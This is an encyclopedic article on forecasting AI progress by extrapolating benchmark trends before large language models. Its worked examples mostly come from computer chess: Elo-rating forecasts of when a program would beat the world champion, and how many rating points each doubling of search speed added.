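# Forecasting AI progress from benchmarks before large language models

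## How a performance record becomes a forecast

Forecasting AI progress from benchmarks means using how fast machines' scores have risen to estimate when they will reach some level of performance. A benchmark is a fixed task or test set with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems over time. From the 1950s to about 2020, researchers made such forecasts for chess, speech and image recognition, machine translation and self-driving cars, among other fields. They usually tried to predict when a machine would match a person.

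The core technique is trend extrapolation, which means fitting a curve to past scores and reading off when it reaches a chosen level. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, call it the simplest forecasting technique and still one of the most valuable. They asked a panel of experts to rate methods from 1 to 5, and the six who rated extrapolation gave it an average of 4.07 for importance and 4.4 for feasibility. They consider it easy to draw the curve but difficult to find a quantity that has enough data and bears on something decision makers care about.

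### The four steps

The forecasts follow the same procedure in every field. A forecaster chooses a measure, compiles a record of the best scores over time, chooses a target, and extends the trend until it reaches the target.

The measure may be a percentage of correct answers, an error rate, a rating of playing strength or the time a program takes to solve a problem. Forecasters often choose a measure because data for it are available. AI Impacts, a research group that collected histories of many technologies to look for sudden jumps, explains in *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* that its choice of trends depended heavily on what data it could find. But easily measured qualities may improve faster than vague ones, particularly when developers use the measure to guide their work, as Katja Grace (2013) points out in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a study of how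 fast software improves. For example, the accuracy of voice recognition in one fixed setting is easy to score, but users may care more about the range of settings in which it works well, which is much harder to score. She therefore expects progress on well-defined measures to overstate progress on what people want.

The forecaster next needs a record of the best score any system had reached by each date. Grace trusts competitions more than histories compiled afterwards, since people tend to write up the problems on which progress was unusually fast. If every system scores close to zero on a task, there is no trend to extend, so Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* limits the method's advantage to tasks that systems can already do with some minimal competence.

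The usual target is a human baseline, the score people get on the same test. Scores vary from person to person, so the forecaster has to decide whose score counts. Luke Muehlhauser (2015), in a study of AI timelines for the Open Philanthropy Project, showed how the purpose of a forecast affects that choice. Someone interested in the job market might ask when machines could replace the median worker in 70 per cent of occupations. Someone worried about losing control of AI might instead ask about the 90th-percentile worker in a few occupations, such as AI research and computer security.

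In chess, "human level" can mean the level of a beginner, an average player or a professional. Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* gives typical Elo ratings of 800, 1500 and 2200 for the three. (Elo ratings measure playing strength, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts their share of the points.) At a steady gain of 50 points a year, a program at the beginner's level would need 14 years to reach the average player and another 14 to reach the professional. The label can also leave unclear who took the test. AI Impacts' *Atari early* reports that the human baseline in one set of results on Atari video games apparently came from professional game testers, who did not seem to be top-level players.

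For a trend that rises in a straight line, the last step is a single division:

years remaining = (target − current score) / yearly gain

On an invented reading test, the best system answered 40 per cent of the questions correctly in 2000, 48 per cent in 2006 and 60 per cent in 2010, an average rise of 2 points a year. If people score 90 per cent, a forecast made in 2010 would assume that this rate continues and predict that machines should match people in (90 − 60) / 2 = 15 years, in 2025.

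Another forecaster could get a different date from the same record. The gain between 2006 and 2010 was 3 points a year, and a forecaster who relies on those years gets 10 years, or 2020. One who keeps the slower rate but sets the target at 96 per cent, the level of expert readers, gets 18 years, or 2028. AI Impacts also had to choose how to weigh different periods in its own data. When a trend ran flat and then steepened, its researchers had to decide whether to treat it as one exponential curve or as two straight lines, as *Discontinuous progress investigation* describes.

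### Linear, exponential and logarithmic scales

Linear growth adds the same amount in each period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in each period. Logarithmic growth is the reverse of exponential growth. The input has to multiply by a fixed factor to add a fixed amount to the output, so each further step takes more input than the last.

One chess program can show all of these at once. Grace gives the example of doubling a program's speed: the number of positions it examines grows exponentially, the number of levels it searches grows logarithmically, and its Elo rating grows linearly. Her sentence mixes growth with each doubling and growth relative to the number of positions. Suppose the program effectively considers b continuations at each ply (one move by one side). To look d plies ahead, it must examine about N = b^d positions, so its depth is d = log N / log b. With b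 = 4, each doubling of N adds exactly half a ply. The figures below are invented and assume that each doubling adds 60 Elo points.

| Doublings of speed | Positions examined | Depth in plies | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 10 | 2000 |
| 1 | 2 million | 10.5 | 2060 |
| 2 | 4 million | 11 | 2120 |
| 10 | about 1 billion | 15 | 2600 |

Each time speed doubles, the number of positions searched also doubles, while search depth and Elo rise by fixed amounts. The same progress therefore looks explosive on a plot of positions and steady on a plot of Elo. Plotted against speed itself, positions grow in proportion, while depth and Elo grow logarithmically, because the tenth doubling requires 512 times as much extra speed as the first and adds the same half ply of depth. Grace makes the general point that progress that is slowing by one measure is always accelerating by some other.

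Growth in computing power helps to explain why performance records so often follow a straight line over time. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) examined chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, and found that an exponential increase in computing power produced a linear improvement in results. Computing power grew exponentially for decades, so scores rose by similar amounts each year. A forecaster who extends such a line assumes, often without saying so, that computing power will keep growing exponentially.

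In CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), a post on a Princeton technology policy blog, the computer scientist Ed Felten considers whether there is a right scale for measuring progress. He compares the Elo rating with ExpElo, a rating he invented by exponentiating Elo. Elo predicts results from the difference between two ratings and ExpElo from their ratio. The predictions are identical, but a program that improves linearly in Elo improves exponentially in ExpElo. Felten prefers Elo as the natural measure because chess officials adopted it to rate human players long before the debate about the pace of AI, and because the US Chess Federation spaces its classes of player evenly along it. A reader replied that games only put players in order of strength, so any number attached to that order is arbitrary. Felten conceded that this was arguably correct for chess, but held that image recognition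 and many other tasks have a clear natural measure, the error rate.

Converting a trend to another scale does not change the forecast date. A straight line in Elo and the matching exponential in ExpElo reach the champion's level on the same day. The date changes when the forecaster draws a straight line on one scale instead of the other. The error rate illustrates this well, whether or not it is a natural measure.

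Suppose the best system on a test got 40 per cent of items wrong in 2000 and 20 per cent in 2004, and that people get 5 per cent wrong. A forecaster could extend the system's record as a straight line, with the error rate falling 5 points a year, or as an exponential, with the error rate halving every four years.

| Year | Straight line | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 40% | 40% |
| 2002 | 30% | 28.3% |
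| 2004 | 20% | 20% |
| 2007 | 5% | 11.9% |
| 2008 | 0% | 10% |
| 2012 | impossible (below zero) | 5% |
| 2016 | impossible (below zero) | 2.5% |

The straight line reaches the human baseline in 2007 and perfection a year later. For the exponential the division becomes

years remaining = halving time × log₂(current error / target error)

which gives 4 × log₂(20 / 5) = 8 years, or 2012. It never reaches zero at all. In 2004 the forecaster has little to choose by, since the two curves differ by less than 2 points at the midpoint of the record and ordinary scatter in the scores would hide that. Some forecasters drew both. In early 2016 the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage extended a game-playing record linearly and exponentially, and added that a serious version would include error bars.

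There are reasons to favour an exponential over a straight line for error rates. A falling straight line eventually drops below zero, which an error rate cannot do. Equal steps in percentage points may also not be equally useful. Grace argues that one more point of translation accuracy adds far more usefulness near 90 per cent than near 30. The data also sometimes fit an exponential. In *More on progress in image recognition*, the blogger srconstantin (2017) plotted the negative logarithm of the error rate for six image benchmarks, so that an exponential decline would appear as a rising straight line. Five of them clearly trended upwards, and some were plainly linear.

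Scores without an obvious maximum can still have a ceiling. Felten cited research by Ken Regan that put perfect chess at a rating of about 3600. The best programs of 2018 were already at 3400 to 3500. Ratings had historically risen by about 50 points a year, so Felten expected growth to level off within a few years. Grace, by contrast, knew of no upper bound on chess performance.

### Dates without a performance record

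Many of the best-known dates for human-level AI were not based on a measured trend in performance, and some came only from a researcher's judgement, given directly or in a survey. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found that the experts contradicted one another. Muehlhauser reports that when Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled the most-cited living AI scientists, the median year given for a 50% chance of machines doing most human jobs was 2050, with a standard deviation of 110 years.

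Muehlhauser had given a reason to expect this in *When Will AI Be Created?* (2013), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Experts judge well when they get feedback on earlier judgements, and nobody gets feedback on the first creation of AI. By 2015 he also suspected that people with no idea when a technology will arrive tend to say 10 to 50 years, because a sooner date seems to require a visible path to the technology and a later one seems overconfident. A date given without supporting detail is also hard to dispute. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling progress in AI*, complained that claims about the pace of AI rarely came with enough detail to test their assumptions or extrapolate from them.

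Limited evidence favours forecasts based on measured trends. Muehlhauser cites a large 2012 review of old technology forecasts by Carie Mullins, which suggested that quantitative trend analysis typically beat expert judgement. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) found that his own predictions were better where he could extrapolate from numbers and worse where he had relied on a few bullish experts. His overall Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, was 0.22. Lower is better, and always answering "50 per cent" would give a score of 0.25. This is a small sample, covering one forecaster's predictions for one year. Every trend forecast also involves judgement, because the forecaster chooses the measure, target and curve.

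Forecasts from computing power alone extrapolate a measured trend, but the trend is in an input to AI rather than its performance. The forecaster estimates how much computation a human brain performs, charts how quickly computing gets cheaper, and projects the year in which that much computation becomes affordable. According to Muehlhauser, most people who tried this for a budget of $1 million got a date between a few years before 2015 and about 2055.

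The weak point is the estimate of the brain's computing power. AI Impacts' *How AI timelines are estimated* notes that nobody knows which details of neurons and their surroundings matter for the brain's information processing, and published estimates differ by many orders of magnitude. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, an error by a factor of 1,000 in the brain estimate would shift the date by about 20 years. The calculation also leaves out software. Muehlhauser illustrates this with the honeybee. Computers have probably matched its brain in raw power for some time, but engineers still cannot build a tiny robot that fends for itself outdoors. He found the close agreement between hardware forecasts and expert surveys interesting but doubted that it meant much, since many of the experts had probably read the hardware forecasts.

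### The change around 2020

Until about 2020 forecasters mostly worked one task at a time, since a chess program's record was little help in predicting progress in translation. That changed with large language models, which learn from very large bodies of text to predict what comes next, because researchers could test a single model on many different tasks. Forecasters also began to extrapolate loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported that multiplying the computing power or data used to train a model by a given factor cuts its loss by a predictable fraction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, lists such relations, known as scaling laws, among the main supports of present-day forecasting.

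Loss followed a smooth curve but had no obvious human baseline. Gruetzemacher and colleagues warned in August 2020 that researchers did not understand what a given loss implied for performance on future tasks, and that task scores often changed much less smoothly than loss. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a later critique on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues more generally that a steady trend may well continue for another year or two without anyone knowing which point on the line corresponds to an important change in the world.

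Newer work has tried to measure performance across many tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines separate benchmarks into one scale and gives each model a single score. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, uses a system's success rates to estimate the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with 50% success. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and forecasters extrapolate it with the same exponential arithmetic applied to the invented error rate above.

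## Chess ratings and the date a computer would beat the champion

Chess federations already rated their human players, so a program that entered tournaments received a rating on the same scale as the champion's. Forecasters therefore had a record and a human baseline in the same units. For a player who leads by d rating points, the Elo formula for the expected share of the points, with a draw counting as half a point, is:

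expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The formula gives equal players an expected score of 0.5. A player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 0.76. The federation raises a player's rating after a better result than the formula predicted and lowers it after a worse one. The formula can also be used in reverse to estimate the difference in strength from a match score. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, a history of the subject, puts a master at 2200 and a grandmaster at 2500. Bobby Fischer's rating peaked at 2785, and Garry Kasparov was the first player to pass 2800.

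### Ten-year forecasts without a trend

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules barred it from competing. He and Allen Newell published the prediction in 1958. According to Conversable Economist's blog post *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), which reprints the passage, Simon based the prediction on the speed of research in the field and on what computers could already do. One computer was designing small electric motors, another played a fair game of checkers, another composed music, and several could play rudimentary chess.

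He had no series of scores to extend, since programs were only just beginning to play complete games. In *ROBOT*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) later graphed the best programs' ratings, starting at about 800, a beginner's level, in 1956. Moravec puts the champion's level at about 2,700. Programs would have had to gain 190 points a year to reach it in ten years, but they gained about a quarter of that.

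Simon never accepted that the forecast had failed. When L. Stephen Coles asked him about it in the 1960s, Simon said he had assumed that more researchers would take up the problem, so the ten years meant ten years' worth of their effort. Coles reported this answer in *Computer Chess*, an article in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's. In a 1998 email exchange with Rapaport, titled *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, Simon called his predictions highly successful and said he would make them again. On Simon's reading, the forecast no longer gives a calendar date, so the passage of time alone cannot disprove it.

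David Levy's bet of August 1968 was not based on a trend either. Levy, the Scottish chess champion, had just won a friendly game against John McCarthy, another founder of AI, at a party in Edinburgh. McCarthy said that a program would beat Levy within ten years, and Levy bet him £500 that none would, as Levy and Newborn (1982) recount in *The Levy Bet*. Their host, Donald Michie, took half of McCarthy's side of the bet. Levy was earning £895 a year at the time. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), he says that a few weeks earlier he had easily beaten a program from the early 1960s, and that he thought McCarthy was being unrealistic. More researchers joined the bet, and the stake grew to £1,250.

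Levy won the bet in Toronto in 1978, beating Chess 4.7, the best program of the day, by 3½ points to 1½. Under the Elo formula, a 70 per cent score corresponds to a lead of 147 points, but Levy thought the real gap was at least 200. He had worked out that the program could calculate only short tactical sequences, so he made moves whose purpose would emerge much later. He lost only the game in which he deliberately tried sharp tactical play. He won a second bet, for five more years, but in 1989 he lost all four games to Deep Thought, a machine built by graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University. Beating him had taken computers twenty-one years, rather than the ten McCarthy had predicted.

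### Forecasts from the rating record

By the mid-1980s programs had been playing in human tournaments for almost twenty years. The first to enter one was MacHack VI, written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It drew one game and lost four in 1966, for a US rating of 1243, according to *Computers and Chess*. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*, by Deep Thought's designers (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990), reports that the best program passed 2000 in 1979, another passed 2200 in 1983, and Deep Thought had reached 2552 by the summer of 1990. Those three figures rise by almost exactly 50 points a year.

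In 1986 Levy extended the trend in chess programs' ratings from 1967 to 1985 and got 1994 as the year a program would reach the champion's level. He and Monty Newborn returned to the question in their 1991 book *How Computers Play Chess*, which recorded the guesses of 43 computer scientists and strong players at the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship. Jay Whitley summarised the book in a 1993 Usenet discussion with Phelps, *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* The mean guess was 2005, leaving out anyone who answered "never", and Whitley put the median at about 2000. Levy's own guess was 2014. A computer beat the champion in 1997, three years after the date Levy got from the ratings and seventeen years before his 1989 guess.

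Robert Hyatt, who wrote the champion program Cray Blitz, guessed the year 2000 in the same poll. By 1993 he had moved his guess to 2010–2020. He had spent a couple of years working on the isolated passed pawn, which can win a game or become a burden to defend, and his program could not distinguish the two cases. This was a real weakness, but programs could keep gaining rating points without fixing it, because a rating depends on a program's overall results.

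In Dr. Dobb's, Coles projected the ratings of the best chess program and the best human player along straight lines. The program gained 40 points a year and the human 2, so the lines crossed in 1997 at a rating of about 2,820. Grace dates this calculation to 1994. Coles doubted that programs would keep improving at a constant rate. Extra search seemed to add less above master level, which could slow their gains, but IBM was also building Deep Blue, a successor to Deep Thought with a planned thousand processors. He concluded that the champion might lose in 1994, three years before the correct date, which the straight lines had given.

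Coles's forecast of 1997 involved some luck. The article gives the strongest program a rating of just over 2,550. A program that started at 2,550 in 1993 and closed the gap at his net rate of 38 points a year would have caught up with the champion in about 2000. His fitted line evidently gave a higher rating than the program actually had.

Two other 1990 forecasts relied more on computing power. Deep Thought's designers expected their next machine, which would be at least a thousand times faster, to beat Kasparov perhaps as soon as 1992. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who tied his predictions to the growing power of microchips, wrote that a computer would defeat the champion by 1998, as The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines* reports.

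| Forecaster | Made in | Basis | Date given | Compared with 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | Recent achievements | By 1967 | 30 years early |
| Levy's graph | 1986 | Ratings, 1967–1985 | 1994 | 3 years early |
| 43 experts (median) | 1989 | Judgement | About 2000 | 3 years late |
| Levy's own guess | 1989 | Judgement | 2014 | 17 years late |
| Deep Thought's designers | 1990 | Speed of the next machine | Perhaps 1992 | 5 years early |
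| Kurzweil | 1990 | Growth of computing power | By 1998 | Correct |
| Hyatt | 1993 | Judgement | 2010–2020 | 13–23 years late |
| Coles's lines | About 1994 | Ratings, 40 points a year | 1997 | Correct |

The forecasts from the two rating trends did well, but they hardly count as independent successes because they drew on much the same history of programs. People also remember and repeat the forecasts that came out right. The experts' median forecast was as close as the one from Levy's graph, although individual experts disagreed by decades.

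A projection in round numbers gives similar dates. Grace puts the best programs of 1980 at a rating of around 2,000. They needed another 800 points to reach 2,800, which would take until 1996 at 50 points a year or until 2000 at 40. Deep Blue's victory came between those dates, in 1997.

This example is chosen with hindsight. Nobody had reached 2,800 by 1980, so a forecaster would have had no particular reason to pick that target, and the yearly gains come from records that continue long after 1980. A line drawn in 1980 from MacHack VI's 1,243 to the 2,000 of 1979 would have risen 58 points a year and reached 2,800 in 1993. The dates also depend on the rating scale. Levy told the Computer History Museum that US and international ratings differed by about 150 points, and that his own US rating was the higher of the two. If the 2,000 is a US rating and the 2,800 an international one, the gap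 is 950 points, and the example's dates move to 1999 and about 2004.

Moravec's graph is smoother than any of these forecasts, rising from about 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997, an average of 46 points a year. He published it in 1998, after Deep Blue had won, so it is a retrospective record. Grace could not find the sources for Moravec's ratings or for Coles's, and the two sets of ratings differ for the early years. Coles rates a machine above 1,000 in about 1950, before anyone had published a program that could play a full game. Regan notes that a chart Moravec made in 1998 runs straight up to Deep Thought II, near 2,700 in the early 1990s, but places Deep Blue well below the line, at 2,700 to 2,750.

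### Winning a match and holding the higher rating

In May 1997 Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the reigning champion, 3½–2½ under standard tournament time controls. It had lost to him 4–2 a year earlier. Levy and Coles had extrapolated ratings, but a short match is weak evidence of a player's rating. Scoring 3½ out of 6 corresponds to a rating lead of 58 points, but if no games were drawn, a player rated 100 points below their opponent would still win at least four of six games about one time in eight.

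Regan tried to estimate strength from the moves, using a later program, Rybka 3, to judge their accuracy and then converting that accuracy into a rating. For the 1997 match he got 2850 ± 190 for Deep Blue and 2585 ± 260 for Kasparov. These ranges overlap, but Kasparov seems to have played well below his usual level. The same method also puts Deep Blue about 300 points ahead in the 1996 match, even though Kasparov won it comfortably. Regan cautions that the method measures accuracy more than the difficulty a player creates for the opponent.

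Some participants in Phelps and Whitley's discussion noticed in 1993 that "defeat" was ambiguous. One of them guessed that a program would win a single game against the champion in 1996 and a match in 2020. Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov in 1996 and won a match against him in 1997, 23 years earlier than the participant had guessed.

Strictly, the rating forecasts predicted when a computer's rating would pass the highest human rating, which happened later. Grace dates this to 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list. The highest human rating up to then was Kasparov's 2851. Measured against that date, Levy's graph was twelve years early and Coles's lines were nine years early.

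Even this comparison depends on treating programs and humans as one pool of players. Elo predictions use only the differences between ratings, so the Swedish testers could add 100 points to every program on their list without changing any prediction for games between them. Two pools share a scale only if enough of their members play each other. The Swedish association plays programs against each other thousands of times on standard hardware, but Regan points out that these games do not link the programs' ratings to human ratings. Over forty years, notable matches between people and machines under tournament conditions included at most a few hundred games, with no more than a dozen for most versions of a machine. The US federation calls any rating from 25 or fewer games provisional. A 51-point lead across the two pools could easily come from how the association set the overall level of its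 ratings.

The 2006 date also applies to programs on ordinary computers, while Deep Blue used specialised chess hardware. Matches against people provide a rough check on that date. In Regan's list of results, Vladimir Kramnik drew 4–4 with the program Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew 3–3 with Deep Junior in 2003. In 2005 the machine Hydra beat the grandmaster Michael Adams 5½–½, and in 2006 Deep Fritz beat Kramnik 4–2. Programs thus seem to have become clearly stronger than the best players in about 2005 or 2006, close to the date from the ratings and eight or nine years after Deep Blue's match.

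### Jumps in the Swedish list

A forecast from a straight line can fail if progress arrives in large jumps. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* (2020) looked for them in the rating of the top program on the Swedish list from 1984 to 2018. Its researchers measured a discontinuity, a jump in a performance record, in years of earlier progress made at once. For a straight trend, the calculation is:

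size in years = (new rating − rating predicted by the trend) / yearly gain

At 50 points a year, a ten-year discontinuity would mean a program rated 500 points above the trend. The largest jump found, in 2008, was equal to four years of progress, or about 200 points.

Part of this jump came from a change in the hardware the Swedish association used for testing. Grace found that in 2008 the association had moved some programs to computers with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores. The average program on the list gained 120 points. A much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead at the same time. Two other rating lists that had not changed their hardware also showed large jumps, so some of the improvement came from better programs.

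Ratings can also shift without any change in the programs. At the start of 2012, all the top programs on one of those other lists dropped by around 200 points, even though the programs from 2011 were still available. Grace took this as a sign that the testers had adjusted their method. AI Impacts took the Swedish figures from Wikipedia without verifying them, but only an error of hundreds of points would overturn its finding that there was no ten-year jump.

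Chess programs kept improving after they reached the human level. The top rating on the Swedish list rose from 2902 in 2006 to 3558 in July 2020, or 47 points a year, close to the rate at which programs had approached Kasparov's level.

### Why the trend held

Chess progress was unusually easy to extrapolate because the rules and scoring stayed the same for decades and, by Coles's figures, the human rating to beat rose only 2 points a year. Exponential growth in computing power also steadily raised computers' ratings. Moravec credits the rise to a few good ideas, stored openings and endings, better scoring of positions and, above all, a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences machines could explore.

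Competition also kept the work going. Yearly tournaments for programs began in 1970, and Levy told the Computer History Museum that programmers talked freely during and between the games and went home with one another's ideas. He considered this exchange the main reason programs improved steadily. When one team or method slowed down, another often took the lead, so record ratings can rise smoothly even when many individual programs have stopped improving. The Northwestern University program Chess 4.0 and its successors dominated the 1970s by moving to faster and faster computers. Special-purpose machines such as Belle and Hitech followed, and then Deep Thought, which searched selected lines more deeply than others.

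The trend in computer chess ratings was not guaranteed to continue. In 1990 Hans Berliner's group, which had built Hitech, concluded from experiments that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. Deep Thought's designers concluded the opposite that same year. Regan judges that Deep Blue fell between the two projections.

The date of the match also depended on IBM. According to Coles, the company expected to spend about a million dollars on Deep Blue, ten times the prize for beating the champion. The draws of 2002 and 2003 suggest that without such a machine the champion might not have lost for several more years. The rating record tracks the strongest systems people chose to build, so a forecaster who extended it also assumed that someone would keep paying for stronger ones.

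### Chess and general ability

Simon and McCarthy both called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study to learn about heredity in general. They hoped researchers would learn about thinking from a machine that played chess well. The trend in computers' ratings could not show whether this happened, because a rating reflects only the results of games.

When McCarthy paid Levy in 1978, he wrote that he did not mind losing, because he had bet on an intelligent program. The progress had come from brute-force programs that examined huge numbers of positions without much understanding of them. Hsu and colleagues similarly wrote that their own machine "sees far but notices little, remembers everything but learns nothing." They did not expect a match with Kasparov to show whether machines could think.

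Deep Thought's Elo rating measured only how well it played chess. The machine had a fast move generator, a search procedure and about 120 adjustable settings for judging positions, and a higher rating meant that these parts worked better together at chess. A high rating is easy to mistake for a sign of wider ability because human grandmasters can also hold a conversation and find their way home.

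Many researchers had reached this conclusion before Deep Blue played Kasparov. Thompson (1990), in *ComputerChess History*, hoped that Go would become the *Drosophila* of AI "where chess has failed". In *IJCAI 1991 Panel*, Marsland and Wilkins called on the AI community to pause and consider what chess meant for its goals. Coles thought that the same approach might work for Go or checkers but would not carry over to robotics or expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions.

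Moravec drew a more optimistic lesson from Deep Blue's match against Kasparov. By his estimate, chess machines had reached champion level with about 3 per cent of a human brain's processing power. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with only 3 per cent efficiency, and took the match as support for his estimate of the brain's power. He expected ordinary computers to match people in more common skills as they grew more powerful than Deep Blue. His argument depends on the efficiency figure, which nobody had measured, and includes little about how programmers would turn the extra power into those skills.

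Coles also pointed out that forecasters had a ready-made linear scale for chess but none for the next problems he listed, which included speech, language, robotics and common sense. Researchers would first have to work out how to measure progress on those problems.

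## How much chess strength each doubling of speed bought

Regan explains that designers of chess machines had few chances to test them against strong human players, so they had to forecast a new machine's rating on the human scale. They usually knew how fast the machine would run, so if they also knew how many rating points each doubling of speed added, they could estimate its strength before building it. Researchers measured that gain by playing copies of one program against each other at different speeds or search depths.

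### From speed to depth

A typical chess position offers about 40 legal moves, so a program that searched every line six plies deep would have to examine 40⁶ positions, or about 4 billion. Programs avoid most of this work with alpha-beta search, which abandons a move as soon as one reply proves it worse than a move already examined. According to *a short history of computer chess*, this gives exactly the same result as a full search but examines only about the square root of the number of positions, or about 64,000 for six plies.

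Each further ply then multiplies the work by about the square root of 40, or 6.3, instead of by 40. This multiplier is the effective branching factor, b. The same history says that one more ply took a fivefold increase in speed, and other writers used 5.5 or 6. The cost of a ply, counted in doublings of speed, is:

doublings per ply = log₂(b)

This gives 2.3 doublings for b = 5, 2.5 for b = 5.5 and 2.6 for b = 6. A machine a thousand times faster, which is ten doublings, could therefore look about four plies further ahead. The value of a ply in rating points follows directly:

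points per ply = points per doubling × log₂(b)

Search trees grow exponentially with depth, so each doubling of speed adds a roughly constant amount of depth. *How difficult is the GVG-AI competition?*, a post about programs that play many different video games, notes that this gives some reason to expect a constant gain in strength from each doubling of computing time. The gain is constant only if every extra ply adds as much strength as the one before, and researchers had to play games to find out whether it did.

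### Belle's matches against itself

Ken Thompson ran the first well-known experiments in the 1970s with Belle, a brute-force chess machine that he and Joe Condon built at Bell Laboratories from several hundred chips worth about $20,000. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, Belle searched 200 positions a second when it was only software and about 160,000 in its final form. At a branching factor of 5.5, that 800-fold gain is enough to search nearly four plies deeper.

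Newborn describes the experiments in his 1997 book on Kasparov's matches with Deep Blue. Thompson had a copy of Belle that searched to a fixed depth play twenty games against a copy that searched one ply deeper, starting at three plies against four and ending at eight against nine. The three-ply copy scored 4 points out of 20 against the four-ply copy, which in turn scored 5½ out of 20 against the five-ply copy. The Elo formula converts these scores as follows:

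- 4 out of 20: 400 × log₁₀(16 / 4) = 241 points
- 5½ out of 20: 400 × log₁₀(14.5 / 5.5) = 168 points

Twenty games are too few to show that the fourth ply was worth more than the fifth. If no games were drawn, chance would typically shift a score like the first one by about 9 percentage points either way, so the 241 could easily have been anywhere from 155 to 360. Thompson then ran a larger experiment in which copies searching four to nine plies all played each other, again in series of twenty games.

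Newborn proposed that doubling the speed of a brute-force program adds 100 rating points, and a player with a 100-point lead is expected to score 64 per cent. With b = 5.5, searching one ply deeper takes 2.46 doublings, so his rule predicts a gain of about 250 points a ply. Condon and Thompson compared the rule with Belle's results in a 1983 chapter on the machine. They found that it held for searches of four to six plies, the range Newborn had observed in existing programs, but that ratings rose more slowly than it predicted at greater depths.

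Levy and Newborn's 1991 book implies a lower value, 77 points a doubling instead of 100. Grace reports its figures as a sixfold increase in speed for each extra ply and a gain of around 200 points a ply, which Thompson measured for ratings between 1,400 and 2,000. The 250 is a product of two round assumptions, while the 200 summarises match results, and the two Belle results above average 205. Each series had only twenty games, which is hardly enough to distinguish a gain of 200 points from one of 250.

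Levy and Newborn also checked their figure against history. Between 1978 and 1989, each extra ply from faster hardware coincided with a 200-point rise in the best programs' ratings. Grace objects that this would leave almost no room for software improvements in those eleven years, which she finds implausible. Most of those programs were already rated above 2,000, where each ply should add fewer points, going by Thompson's results.

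### Smaller gains at higher speeds

Grace notes that the gains in Thompson's results slowed at ratings above 2,000 and depths beyond seven plies, and Newborn found a similar slowdown when he repeated the study at greater depths. Thompson allowed for the slowdown in his own forecast. In a 2005 oral history, he recalled a back-of-the-envelope calculation from the early 1980s that a program would compete for the world title at 12 or 13 plies. Belle searched eight plies, and he said its rating was probably 2,300. At 250 points a ply, it would have passed a champion's rating of 2,700 by the tenth ply. His estimate of 12 or 13 implies only 80 to 100 points for each ply beyond the eighth.

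Later programs ran fast enough on ordinary computers for much larger experiments. For *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)* (2013), Laskos played the program Houdini 3 against itself, with one copy examining twice as many positions per move as the other. He played about 5,000 games for each of the first six doublings and 1,000 or 2,000 for each later one. The first doubling, from 2,000 positions to 4,000, added 303 points. The eleventh added 79, and a twelfth, run later, added 78.

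In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke (2021) worked in the other direction, halving the thinking time of the program Stockfish 8 twelve times. The program started at a rating of 3302, examining 17.5 million positions a move. The first halving lowered its rating by 14 points and the last by 335. The table compares every second doubling at the speeds that both experiments covered.

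| Positions per move (approximate) | Houdini 3 | Stockfish 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 to 8,000 | 280 | 335 |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | 208 | 277 |
| 64,000 to 128,000 | 156 | 175 |
| 256,000 to 512,000 | 134 | 67 |
| 1 million to 2 million | 93 | 35 |
| 4 million to 8 million | 78 | 20 |

The Stockfish figures are noisier. Hippke played only 100 games for some of the steps, which leaves a typical error of 20 points or more, and the gains from neighbouring steps can be as far apart as 35 and 108 points. Still, both programs gained far more from a doubling at low speeds than at high ones. Komodo 9.3 followed the same pattern in a series recorded by Chess Programming Wiki. It gained 144 points when its time rose from 10 to 20 seconds a game, but only 51 from the eighth doubling, to about 43 minutes.

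To extend such a curve, a forecaster has to decide how quickly the gains will keep shrinking. Laskos fitted a curve to his results, added up the gains from all future doublings and concluded that a perfect program would be rated 4,877 on one of the main computer rating lists. He also proposed a rule of thumb that a doubling adds 18,100 / (ln N)² points, where N is the number of positions per move. Another forum member added up the gains from this formula and got a ceiling of about 4,540 to 4,590. The two formulas describe the same games, but their ceilings differ by about 300 points.

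### Testing the explanations

The simplest explanation is that strong players draw most of their games, so even a clearly better program cannot win often enough to build a large lead. Laskos published the wins, losses and draws for every step, so this explanation can be tested by leaving out the draws.

| Doubling | Share of games drawn | Wins per loss for the faster copy | Gain, all games | Gain, decisive games only |
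|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 16% | 11.0 | 303 | 416 |
| 6th | 38% | 5.2 | 156 | 287 |
| 12th | 64% | 4.1 | 78 | 247 |

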